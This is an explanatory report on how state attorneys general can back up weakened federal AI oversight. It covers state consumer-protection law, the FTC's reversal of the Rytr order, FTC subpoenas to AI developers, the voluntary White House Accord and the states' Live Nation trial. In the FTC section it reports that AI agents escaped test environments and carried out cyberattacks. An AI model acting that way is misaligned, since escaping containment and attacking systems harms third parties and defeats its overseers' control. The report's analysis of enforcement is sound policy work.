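# State attorneys general as a backstop for federal AI oversight in the United States

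## State attorneys general and what a backstop would have to do

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. The office represents the state in court, advises state agencies, and investigates and sues companies on the public's behalf. Its work overlaps with that of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Department of Justice (DOJ). Since 2025, federal agencies have dropped some cases, softened some orders and declined to regulate parts of the AI industry, and several states have promised to step in. *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying, "if they're not going to do it, we'll do it."

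Bonta was describing a backstop, an enforcer that can stop or remedy a harm when the enforcer expected to act does not. For AI, the job has two parts. The first is ordinary consumer protection for people who lose money, privacy or health by using AI products. The second is the safety of the most advanced systems, whose failure could hurt people who never dealt with the developer.

### The enforcers

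The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) counts 56 attorneys general, including one for each state, one for the District of Columbia and five for the territories. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. The governor appoints the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, while the legislature chooses in Maine and the state supreme court in Tennessee. Attorneys general act for the state and its residents as a whole, so a parent whose child was harmed through a chatbot can complain to the office but cannot hire it as a lawyer.

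Most state attorneys general are elected, which gives them a reason to take up problems that voters care about. In *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), the law firm Benesch counts this among the reasons attorneys general, rather than federal regulators, now lead AI enforcement.

Other state and local officials can act too. California has a privacy agency, and its governor chose Rohit Chopra, a former head of the CFPB, to run a new Business and Consumer Services Agency due to open in July 2026. District attorneys prosecute crimes locally, and Sokol notes that these can include violations of state antitrust law. Some city attorneys, including those of California's largest cities, can file civil consumer cases. Attorneys general matter most because they have statewide authority, broad statutes and a long history of working together.

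### How a case runs

Most cases start with somebody outside the office. *State Attorneys General* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2024), a presentation by defense lawyers and state enforcement staff, lists the usual triggers: consumer complaints, advocacy groups, news reports, competitors, and other agencies, including federal ones. An office that relies on complaints will tend to hear about harms that people notice, and is less likely to hear about a dangerous capability that only the developer's own tests have revealed.

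The next step is the investigative subpoena, often called a civil investigative demand. According to *Consumer Protection*, a chapter of NAAG's handbook (Stempson 2018), most attorneys general can issue one before filing suit, and many can require documents, written answers and sworn statements. Private plaintiffs rarely have a similar power, and usually have to file a complaint and survive a motion to dismiss before they see a company's internal records.

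If the conduct reaches several states, their attorneys general may investigate or sue together in a multistate action. No rule sets a minimum number of members. A few lead states and an executive committee spend most of the time and money. According to NAAG's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions* (2021), multistate actions were producing about 25 to 35 settlements a year. The modern practice began with a General Motors settlement in the late 1970s. The largest settlement is the 1998 agreement between 46 states and the tobacco industry, under which the companies have paid more than $200 billion and accepted limits on marketing to young people.

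Most investigations that succeed end in a settlement, which takes one of two forms. In an assurance of voluntary compliance, the company promises to change its conduct and the state files no complaint. Stempson writes that breaking this promise typically counts as prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove the case unless the company rebuts it. In a consent decree, the state files a complaint, a judge enters the agreed terms as an order, and a company that disobeys risks contempt of court. Each state files its own settlement in its own courts unless a federal partner or some other ground brings the matter into federal court.

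If talks fail, the attorney general sues, usually for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), restitution for the people harmed, and civil penalties.

### Reaching AI without an AI statute

The law behind most of these cases is a UDAP law, a statute against unfair or deceptive acts or practices in trade. Every state has one. The federal counterpart is section 5 of the FTC Act, and the state statutes follow it in outline though their wording varies a good deal. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, set out the federal elements. A practice is deceptive if:

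- it misleads a consumer or is likely to;
- the consumer's reading of it is reasonable in the circumstances;
- the claim is material, meaning that it bears on the consumer's choice.

A practice is unfair if:

- it causes substantial injury to consumers or is likely to;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

A hypothetical company sells an AI agent that pays household bills. Its website says that an outside laboratory tested the agent and that the agent cannot send money without the owner's approval. No laboratory tested it, the company's own logs show that it sometimes pays without asking, and several hundred customers lose money.

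The deception claim is straightforward. The website misled buyers who read its statement in the ordinary sense, and people choosing software to handle their bank account care whether it can spend without permission. The attorney general only has to show that the statement was false, which subpoenaed logs would probably do, and does not have to prove that the agent is badly engineered or explain how its model works. An unfairness claim is also available and, like the deception claim, does not need a statute that mentions AI. The customers lost money, they could not inspect the agent, and automatic payment would still be convenient with an approval step.

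Several attorneys general have said they read their laws this way. In April 2024, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell issued an advisory on how existing consumer protection, civil rights and privacy law applies to AI. She warned that misrepresenting the reliability or safety of an AI system would break state law, according to ArcaMax's *Artificial Intelligence must comply with consumer protection laws, Mass. AG says*. Connecticut's William Tong released a similar memorandum, described in his office's *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Texas had already gone beyond guidance. In 2024, according to Benesch, its attorney general used the state's general deceptive practices act to investigate a healthcare AI company over allegedly false claims about a generative AI product.

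If the company had said nothing about safety, the state could argue deception only from what the company failed to disclose, and would have to rely mostly on unfairness. Unfairness is harder to establish. Gillis and colleagues find little guidance on what "substantial injury" or "reasonably avoidable" means when an algorithm makes the decision. Some states have not allowed unfairness claims at all. New York's attorney general could sue under the state's general consumer statute only for deception until the FAIR Act, which Cleary Gottlieb dates to February 2026, added unfair and abusive conduct. State UDAP laws also exempt some industries that use automated decisions. Seven states exclude most lenders, fourteen exclude utilities and twenty-one exclude insurers.

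The fit is even looser for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. A false statement in a published safety policy may be deceptive, if a court accepts that it influenced customers. But the victim of a serious accident might be a hospital or a bank with no connection to the developer, and the worst harms have not happened yet. The words "likely to" let a state sue before anyone is hurt, but the state would have to prove that harm was likely, which takes a kind of technical evidence that a false-advertising case does not require.

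Attorneys general have other tools for such cases. They can ask a court to end a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. NAAG's *What Attorneys General Do* also lists representing the public's interest in charitable trusts as one of their roles, which matters for AI companies with nonprofit parents.

### Suing for the whole population, and under federal law

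A UDAP statute names the attorney general as its enforcer, so the right to sue is seldom in doubt. In other cases, especially in federal court, a state may rely on parens patriae, its power to sue to protect the interests of its residents as a whole. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alfred L. Snapp & Son, Inc. v. Puerto Rico* (1982). Puerto Rico had sued apple growers in Virginia, alleging that they turned away Puerto Rican workers in favor of foreign ones. The trial judge dismissed the case because it involved only 787 jobs in a population of nearly three million.

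The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. It held that a state must have an interest of its own, apart from the claims of particular people, and that the health and well-being of its residents in general, "both physical and economic", is such an interest. The injury must affect a sufficiently substantial part of the population, but indirect effects count toward that. NAAG's *Court Affirms States' Parens Patriae Standing in Antitrust Case* summarizes a 2022 ruling by a federal court in Pennsylvania that states could seek an injunction against drug makers whether or not individual citizens might win cases of their own. A state suing over AI therefore need not wait for a large number of identified victims, provided it can describe a concrete harm that spreads through its population.

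Congress has also given the states parts of federal law to enforce. Andrews (2024), in *State Attorney General Enforcement of Federal Statutes*, collects dozens of these provisions, and their terms differ in ways that matter for a backstop:

- In antitrust, an attorney general can sue as parens patriae for residents who lost money and recover three times the damage. When the DOJ has brought a case that a state could also bring, it must notify the state and, on request, share its investigative files as far as the law permits.
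- Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 statute that created the CFPB, an attorney general can sue most financial companies for breaking the act itself. Against a national bank the state can enforce only the CFPB's regulations. It must normally send the CFPB its complaint before filing, and the CFPB can intervene, move the case to federal court and appeal.
- Under the law that protects consumer reviews, a state cannot bring a federal claim against a company while the FTC has its own case pending against that company over the same violation.

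A rule that bars state suits while a federal case is pending would let a weak federal case block a stronger state one. The DOJ's files help a state only if the DOJ has investigated. States also cannot enforce section 5 of the FTC Act, the broadest federal consumer provision, because Congress never authorized them to. *State Enforcement of Federal Law*, a law review article, argues that federal statutes that states can also enforce still give them real influence, because attorneys general can enforce them more intensively and press their own readings of the text. Lehner (2018), in *Dissenting by Enforcing*, looks instead to state consumer statutes as an answer to weak federal enforcement. State law is a stronger basis for a backstop because claims under it do not usually depend on whether a federal agency has filed a case.

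### Overlap as a safety device

Having two governments police the same company may make oversight more reliable, even though it can look wasteful. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for this kind of redundancy in a 1969 article in *Public Administration Review*. He began with a flight on which the rudder partly failed and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau credited the reliability of airliners to the fact that each is "a very redundant system". Public administrators of his day wanted organizations with no duplicated parts, which work only if every part works. Landau's answer, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that enough unreliable components can form a reliable whole. Reliability also grows much faster than the number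 of spare parts.

Applied to law enforcement, redundancy means overlap between enforcers such that one can succeed where another fails. Suppose that *n* enforcers could each take up a case, and that each does so with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that one of them stays out is 1 − *p*, the chance that they all stay out is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and so the chance that at least one acts is

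1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 10%, a single enforcer is a poor safeguard, but the chance that at least one of ten acts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A 30% chance of one event that disables all ten, such as preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law), lowers that to 0.7 × 65%, or about 46%. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates of how often states act.

| Enforcers, each at 10% | At least one acts, if independent | With a 30% chance that one event disables all |
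|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% |
| 50 | 99% | 70% |

The right-hand column cannot exceed 70%, however many states join. So once enough states have joined, winning a preemption fight does more for the public than recruiting another attorney general.

Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, restates the engineers' condition that backups multiply reliability when their risks of failure are independent. The backups on a DC-10 did not fail independently in 1989, when debris from a failed engine cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, although each had its own pumps and fluid. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a study of guards at nuclear sites, calls this common-mode error and describes two other ways backups can backfire: social shirking, in which each guard relaxes because others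 are on duty, and overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they trust the backup. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, added guards to a simulated security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

All three problems probably have counterparts among the states. Preemption is the obvious common-mode error, and an adverse appeals court ruling on a shared legal theory could be another. An attorney general with a small budget may leave an expensive AI case to California. Congress might find it easier to cut a federal agency if members believe the states will do the agency's work.

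The states' choice of cases is correlated too. Dishman observes in *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions* that enforcers are often drawn to the same large, wealthy companies, so several may pursue one defendant over the same events. Multistate groups strengthen this correlation because they exist partly to avoid duplicated work, and they save money by letting a few lead states investigate for everyone. If ten offices wait for the same lead state, and that state acts 10% of the time, the chance of any action is back at 10%.

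However, dependence between the federal and state levels can work in the public's favor. Some attorneys general act because a federal agency has stepped back, as Bonta's remark suggests, and many belong to the party that does not hold the White House. For them, *p* rises just when the backstop is needed. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, which examines overlap between government and private plaintiffs, concludes that redundancy can make up for errors, thin resources and missing information if the enforcers are diverse. This conclusion carries over to the fifty attorneys general, whose offices differ in their politics, statutes and courts and therefore provide a better backstop than fifty identical offices would.

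### Five tests for a backstop

The formula measures only whether somebody acts, but a state can act late, act on weak evidence, or settle for an unenforceable promise. Five questions therefore apply to each state case.

1. Did a state act? A subpoena, a settlement or a lawsuit counts. An advisory stating that existing law covers AI does not, though it may make a later case easier.
2. How fast did it act? The clock runs from the first public sign of harm to the first enforceable limit on the company. Developers replace their models within months, so an order that takes three years may govern a product no longer on sale.
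3. What evidence did it have? Internal documents, test results and sworn testimony let a state challenge a company's account of its own system. An office working from news reports and published policies mostly has to take that account as given.
4. What binding result did it win? Court orders and formal assurances bind a company, while letters do not. In 2021 a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to Facebook urging it to give up a version of Instagram for children. The company shelved the plan, but the letter gave no state a way to stop it from trying again.
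5. Did the result protect people beyond that state? An attorney general sues for the residents of one state, and a company can sometimes comply there and change nothing elsewhere. After the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, fifty attorneys general obtained a $425 million restitution fund and security changes that applied nationwide. A state acting alone gets that reach only if the company agrees to it, if a court orders it, or if running a separate version of the product for one state costs more than changing it for everyone.

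## What federal agencies stopped doing on AI, and what they resumed

State attorneys general matter as a backstop only where federal oversight of AI falls short, which it does slightly on false advertising and much more on safety rules. Since January 2025, the FTC has canceled an order against one AI company and begun two large inquiries into others. Over the same period, the White House has asked AI developers for promises but imposed no binding safety rules.

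### The FTC's cases of 2024

In September 2024 the FTC, then led by Lina Khan, announced cases against five companies as part of Operation AI Comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency accused them of using AI to "supercharge" deceptive or unfair conduct, and its staff noted that three of the five cases involved deceptive business opportunities, an old kind of fraud. Another defendant, DoNotPay, had advertised its subscription service as a "robot lawyer".

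Those four cases were about what a company had told its own customers. In its case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant by subscription, the FTC instead accused the company of selling a tool that its customers could use to deceive other people.

The tool wrote product reviews and testimonials. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells's summary of the complaint, some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and the tool's "likely only use" was to produce fake ones. The FTC alleged that Rytr violated section 5 both by giving others the means to mislead the public (the "means and instrumentalities" theory) and by offering to produce reviews in bulk without regard for their accuracy, which it called unfair.

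Rytr settled, and the consent order of December 16, 2024 banned it from selling any service dedicated to, or promoted for, generating consumer reviews or testimonials. The ban did not cover the rest of its writing service. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

### Why the FTC reversed the Rytr order

Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which instructed the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, the commission voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order, its first action under that instruction, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were then the only members of the five-seat commission, according to the news site Broadband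 Breakfast.

The commission gave its reasons in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. It found that courts had accepted the means-and-instrumentalities theory in at least three situations, and that Rytr's conduct fitted none of them:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material. Rytr had created none itself.
- The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit.
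- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to break the law. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew this, or that anyone had ever published one of the reviews.

The commission concluded that the unfairness claim also failed because the complaint contained no facts showing that the tool was likely to cause substantial injury or that the injury would outweigh the tool's benefits. It reasoned that if Rytr had broken no law, the order protected nobody and any burden it placed on AI was undue.

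This reflects the administration's broader argument that it is correcting overreach. Ferguson had written in his dissent that the theory against Rytr would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones, and risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". In Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025), Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's consumer protection director, called it "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty" to condemn a service because someone might misuse it. The same day, according to the law firm Baker Botts, the FTC sent ten companies warning letters about fake reviews. The agency's position was therefore to pursue people who deceive consumers rather than the makers of general tools.

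The 2024 majority could reasonably reject the comparison with pencils, because its order applied only to a service sold for writing reviews, while pencils are sold for general use. The volume of output was also some evidence of what Rytr had reason to know, since a subscriber who generates thousands of reviews has probably not bought thousands of products. But the majority never showed that any of those reviews had reached a shopper, and an unfairness claim requires a likely injury. The overreach argument is therefore stronger against the complaint than against the remedy, which was narrow and which Rytr had accepted.

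Lawyers disagree about how far the reversal goes. Baker Botts reads it as raising the threshold for AI cases from potential harm to actual harm. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) describes a narrower change, a refusal to rely mainly on speculative misuse by customers. The commission's wording supports the narrower reading, because it repeated the statutory words "likely to cause" and accepted that a supplier with reason to know of the misuse can be liable.

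The distinction matters for frontier developers because many fears about their models concern what users will do with them. A general model has many honest uses, so if the FTC followed its reasoning in Rytr, it would look for proof that the developer knew of the misuse or that injury was likely. The best proof would usually be in the developer's own test results and abuse reports.

The reversal also exposed a weakness in FTC orders. The agency can reopen one on its own initiative if it decides the public interest requires it, and the standard is no higher than the one it met to issue the order. It normally has to give the company notice and thirty days to answer, but Rytr consented and waived those rights, so no party to the proceeding had a reason to defend the ban. A state-court consent decree is harder to undo because a judge has to agree.

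### The inquiries into chatbots and frontier developers

Three months before the Rytr vote, the same chairman had opened an inquiry into AI companions. On September 11, 2025, the FTC demanded information from Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they measure, test and monitor the harm their chatbots may do to children and teenagers, according to MLex's *US FTC begins probe of AI-powered chatbots under wide-ranging 6(b) authority* (2025). Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency compel companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything. Ashley Gold called the inquiry a rare rebuke from the Trump administration over AI safety in Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). The inquiry gave the FTC access to internal information, which is one of the five tests for a backstop. But the FTC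 cannot use a study to order a company to change its product. It would have to bring a case to do that.

The FTC began a broader investigation in the summer of 2026. On September 30, it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology poses to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covered METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

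On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi's source said the agency also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas the next day, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas appear to be the latest public step.

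The Rytr reasoning is less of an obstacle in these incidents because the developers' own agents did the damage, without any customer misuse. The harder problem is that the owner of a hacked website may never have been the developer's customer. That may be why the demands cover marketing material, which could support an ordinary deception case.

In autumn 2026, state and federal enforcers were working on the same companies at the same time. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about two weeks before the FTC did (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On the day the federal demands went out, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI over what it had told users about the safety of its chatbot (Curi). This overlap is closer to Landau's idea of redundancy than to states filling in for an absent federal regulator.

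### Promises in place of rules

Investigations cover what a company has already done. The federal government has chosen to handle future risks mostly through voluntary commitments. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Trump's June 2026 order restored some federal oversight of AI. It told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The access is voluntary, and the government gained no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

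The White House Accord followed on September 29, 2026. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it, committing to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball describes it as a nonbinding framework and cites Semafor reporting that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had circulated the preliminary version. The vice president presented the Accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

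The Accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with administration officials on December 3, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
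| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The controls are meant to keep models from accessing digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such access was behind the 2026 incidents, so the promises address a real problem. But they are easy to meet formally, since a company meets the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

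The administration has used sterner language about incidents. The FTC's chairman is one of the leaders of its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In October those leaders told developers that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

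State law could give the Accord some force that its signers did not give it. If a company tells customers that an outside auditor monitors its models when none does, it would face the same deception claim as the seller of the bill-paying agent.

### Four meanings of retreat

A federal retreat on AI may mean any of four things, and a state acting alone can make up for some of them better than others.

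| Meaning of "retreat" | Example | Can one state make it good? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping cases | The CFPB abandons suits against financial companies | Largely, for its own residents |
| Narrowing legal theories | The FTC sets aside the Rytr order | Yes, if its own courts accept the broader theory |
| Declining to make rules | The White House relies on the Accord | Partly, and the legislature usually has to act |
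| Opposing state rules | The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws | No |

Dropped cases are the easiest for states to replace. When a federal agency abandons a suit, the conduct usually still violates the state's UDAP law, and the attorney general can file a new complaint. The state must file before its own time limit expires and may have to gather the evidence again.

A narrower federal theory does not bind a state court interpreting a state statute. An attorney general could bring a case like the one against Rytr, and could first use a subpoena to find out whether customers had published the reviews, which was the largest gap in the FTC's complaint. However, many state courts look to the FTC when they interpret their own laws. Connecticut's unfair trade practices act directs judges to be guided by the FTC's interpretations of section 5, so a defendant there would cite the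 Rytr reversal.

Attorneys general mostly cannot set rules, because a lawsuit covers what one company did, and a general duty to test models or report accidents normally requires a statute. Legislatures in California and New York have begun to create such duties by passing transparency laws for frontier developers. New York's law requires developers to publish safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts. States can demand information this way, but they do not have the classified knowledge that the National Security Agency uses to test models for dangerous cyber skills.

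No state alone can overcome federal opposition to state law. A state can defend its statute in court, but federal judges decide whether federal law preempts it, and Congress can change that outcome for every state at once. Such opposition is the common-mode failure described earlier, and it also threatens the state rules that would substitute for missing federal rules.

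## Live Nation: states finish a trial after the Justice Department settles

The Live Nation case is an antitrust case about concert tickets, but it matters for AI oversight because it is the clearest recent example of states taking over a large lawsuit from a federal partner. The DOJ settled one week into the trial, and 33 states and the District of Columbia went on without it and won. However, the verdict has not yet forced Live Nation to change anything, and the states had almost two years of joint preparation before the DOJ left.

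### The joint suit

Live Nation promotes concerts, manages artists and controls many venues. In 2010 it bought Ticketmaster after the DOJ allowed the purchase with conditions. Koenig (2026) reports in *AGs' Win Over Live Nation Leaves DOJ Watching From The Side* that the DOJ added new conditions in 2019, alleging that Live Nation had not complied with the old ones.

In May 2024 the DOJ and 30 state and district attorneys general sued to undo the purchase (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Sues Live Nation-Ticketmaster for Monopolizing Markets*). The coalition later grew to 39 states and the District of Columbia. The main claim was monopolization under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals instead of competing with them.

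The allegations, as summarized by the law firm Paul, Weiss, were that Ticketmaster handled at least 80% of primary ticketing (first sales, not resales) at major concert venues, and that Live Nation protected that share by threatening to send its tours elsewhere if a venue chose another ticket seller. Live Nation also allegedly owned or controlled 60 of the top 100 amphitheaters and required artists to hire it as their promoter if they wanted to play its large amphitheaters, a practice antitrust lawyers call tying.

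In February 2026 Judge Arun Subramanian of the federal court in Manhattan sent the ticketing, amphitheater and tying claims to trial. He dismissed the claim that Live Nation had also monopolized concert promotion. Bloomberg's *Live Nation Loses Bid for Full Dismissal of Antitrust Suit* suggested that the dismissal might make a breakup less likely, because the plaintiffs had argued that the company's conduct in ticketing and its conduct in promotion reinforced each other.

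### One week to take over the case

The trial opened on March 2, 2026. The DOJ and Live Nation signed a settlement term sheet that Thursday. They did not tell Judge Subramanian about the negotiations until Friday, or give him a copy of the term sheet until Monday, March 9, when the DOJ announced the deal. He called the lack of transparency "mind boggling", according to Bloomberg's *Live Nation Judge Orders Settlement Talks With States* (2026). The states complained that the DOJ had kept them out of the talks as well.

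Six states eventually joined the settlement. Bloomberg's *States to Resume Trial Seeking Live Nation Breakup on Monday* (2026) names them as Arkansas, Iowa, Mississippi, Nebraska, Oklahoma and South Dakota. Koenig reports that DOJ officials had hoped for at least ten. The states that refused included Texas and Florida as well as California and New York, so the split did not simply follow party lines.

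On March 9, most of those states asked for a mistrial, which would have let them start again later with a new jury. In their motion, the Proceeding Plaintiff States (2026), as they called themselves, argued that the settlement had irreparably prejudiced them before the jurors and put at risk their access to experts, witnesses, trial exhibits and support staff. According to MLex's *States call for mistrial in US case against Live Nation* (2026), they said the DOJ had led the case up to and during the first week of trial.

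Judge Subramanian ordered the states and Live Nation to spend the week negotiating and did not rule on the motion. He also refused the states' request for 60 days to prepare. When an in-house lawyer for Live Nation said there was "zero chance" of a deal by Friday, Subramanian replied, "Not with that attitude." Most of the states did not reach a deal by then.

By the end of the week the states had solved their two most urgent problems, finding a way to retain the DOJ's expert witness and hiring trial lawyers, and had withdrawn the mistrial motion, according to The Verge. Their new lead counsel, Jeffrey Kessler of Winston & Strawn, had won an antitrust case against the National Collegiate Athletic Association that went to the U.S. Supreme Court.

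Testimony resumed on March 16. *States continue antitrust case against Live Nation and Ticketmaster after DOJ settles* (Neumeister, 2026) reported that Subramanian asked the jurors whether they had heard any news about the trial during the break, and none raised a hand. A lawyer from the New York attorney general's office questioned the first witness, the chief executive of Live Nation's main competitor, AEG Presents. Three days later, Kessler said the states would finish after roughly a week of witnesses, a much shorter case than the DOJ had planned, according to the trade magazine Pollstar.

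### The verdict

On April 15, after four days of deliberation, the jury found for the states on every claim. Manatt's *Federal Jury Finds Live Nation and Ticketmaster Act as Monopoly* reports 13 "yes" answers on liability and 34 more on whether competition had been harmed, one for each plaintiff state and one for the District of Columbia. The jurors also found violations of the antitrust, unfair competition or trade practices laws of nine states, including California, Florida, New York and Tennessee.

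The jury put the overcharge at $1.72 for each ticket that Ticketmaster sold at a major concert venue. The finding covers residents of 21 states and the District of Columbia, according to *A Look At The Court's Next Steps In Live Nation Antitrust Case* (Dintzer, Heaven and Alvarez, 2026). The judge still has to decide how many tickets it applies to. Live Nation says the total overcharge is less than $150 million, which implies fewer than about 87 million tickets. Federal antitrust law triples the damages, so the company's own figure would allow an award of up to $450 million.

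The acting head of the DOJ's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, called the verdict "a fantastic outcome for the American people". He said the public had gained both instant relief from the settlement and a finding of liability for the states that stayed in the case.

### What the DOJ accepted and what the states want

On May 21, the New York Attorney General (2026) filed the coalition's first list of proposed remedies. The table compares the list with the DOJ's deal, using terms from Paul, Weiss and from MLex's *US DOJ files impact statement on Live Nation deal* (2026).

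| Issue | DOJ settlement | States' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ticketmaster | Live Nation keeps it | Live Nation sells it, with limits on returning to ticketing |
| Exclusive ticketing contracts | Four years at most | No enforcement of existing exclusivity at major venues; limits or a ban on new long-term deals |
| Retaliation against venues | Banned | Banned |
| Amphitheaters | Live Nation gives up 13 exclusive booking agreements | Live Nation sells enough amphitheaters, and cancels enough leases or booking deals, to end its national and local monopolies |
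| Artists who use another promoter | May rent the amphitheaters on equal terms | The same, and possibly competitive bidding for some stops on each tour |
| Service fees | Capped at 15% at Live Nation's amphitheaters | No cap |
| Money | A fund of about $280 million for state claims | Damages, civil penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |
| Oversight | Eight-year decree with compliance monitoring | New independent monitor with real-time access to company records |

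The two lists overlap on conduct, and the DOJ's goes further on fees. The main difference is that only the states' list includes a sale of Ticketmaster. A company that controls both tours and ticketing can profit by using one to win business for the other. A sale would remove that motive, while a ban on retaliation leaves it in place and works only if someone notices each breach, which is hard when a threat to a venue may be just a remark on the phone.

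The DOJ had already tried conduct rules on Live Nation twice. In a comment to the court, AEG (2026) described "the practical difficulties of detecting and remedying the company's exclusionary conduct" under the earlier decrees. AEG competes with Live Nation in both promotion and ticketing and would gain from a breakup, so its view deserves somewhat less weight. But the DOJ itself had alleged in 2019 that Live Nation was not following the first set of conditions.

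The states may not get what they asked for. Their list is an opening position, and Paul, Weiss notes that courts rarely order breakups in cases about a company's conduct.

### Relief now or later

The DOJ defends its settlement mainly on the grounds of speed. Stanley Woodward, the official overseeing the antitrust division, summarized the argument as "Real reform, real accountability, today." In a court filing quoted in Complete Music Update's *US Department Of Justice defends its Live Nation settlement* (2026), the department cited the "time, expense, uncertainty and risks" of finishing the trial, arguing about remedies and defending the result on appeal.

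Settling in March also avoided the risk of losing at trial, since nobody knew then that the jury would side with the plaintiffs. Carl Hittinger, an antitrust lawyer at BakerHostetler, told Koenig that the states were "lucky they won" and that a loss "would have put everything in jeopardy". The settlement also covers artist promotion and venue booking, where the judge had already thrown out the government's claims, so the DOJ obtained some terms it could no longer have won at trial. There is also a penalty for breaking the settlement's promises, which Bloomberg's *Live Nation's DOJ Settlement Is Good Deal for States, Consumers*, an opinion article, puts at $5 million per violation.

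The states replied that quick relief is worth little if the monopoly remains. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, said the deal "fails to address the monopoly at the center of this case", according to Regulatory Oversight's *State AGs Reject Federal Live Nation Deal and Press Ahead* (2026).

The states also pointed out that the settlement itself could slow them down. Under the Tunney Act, the public has 60 days to comment on a DOJ antitrust settlement, and a judge must then decide whether it is in the public interest before it becomes final. In their May letter, the states asked to start gathering evidence on remedies during that review, because its timing was uncertain and their residents would go on suffering the harm the jury had found. Live Nation wanted the review and its own motions finished first. Dintzer and colleagues report that Subramanian sided with Live Nation on the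 sequence on June 3. The states therefore had to wait for those motions and for the review of a settlement the DOJ had presented as the faster route.

The deal has not been especially fast either. In late November, more than eight months after the signing, the judge still had not approved it. The DOJ would have had a much stronger argument if it had secured an enforceable order in the spring. It could still be right that settling is faster overall, since Dintzer and colleagues do not expect the litigation to end before 2028.

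### The case in late 2026

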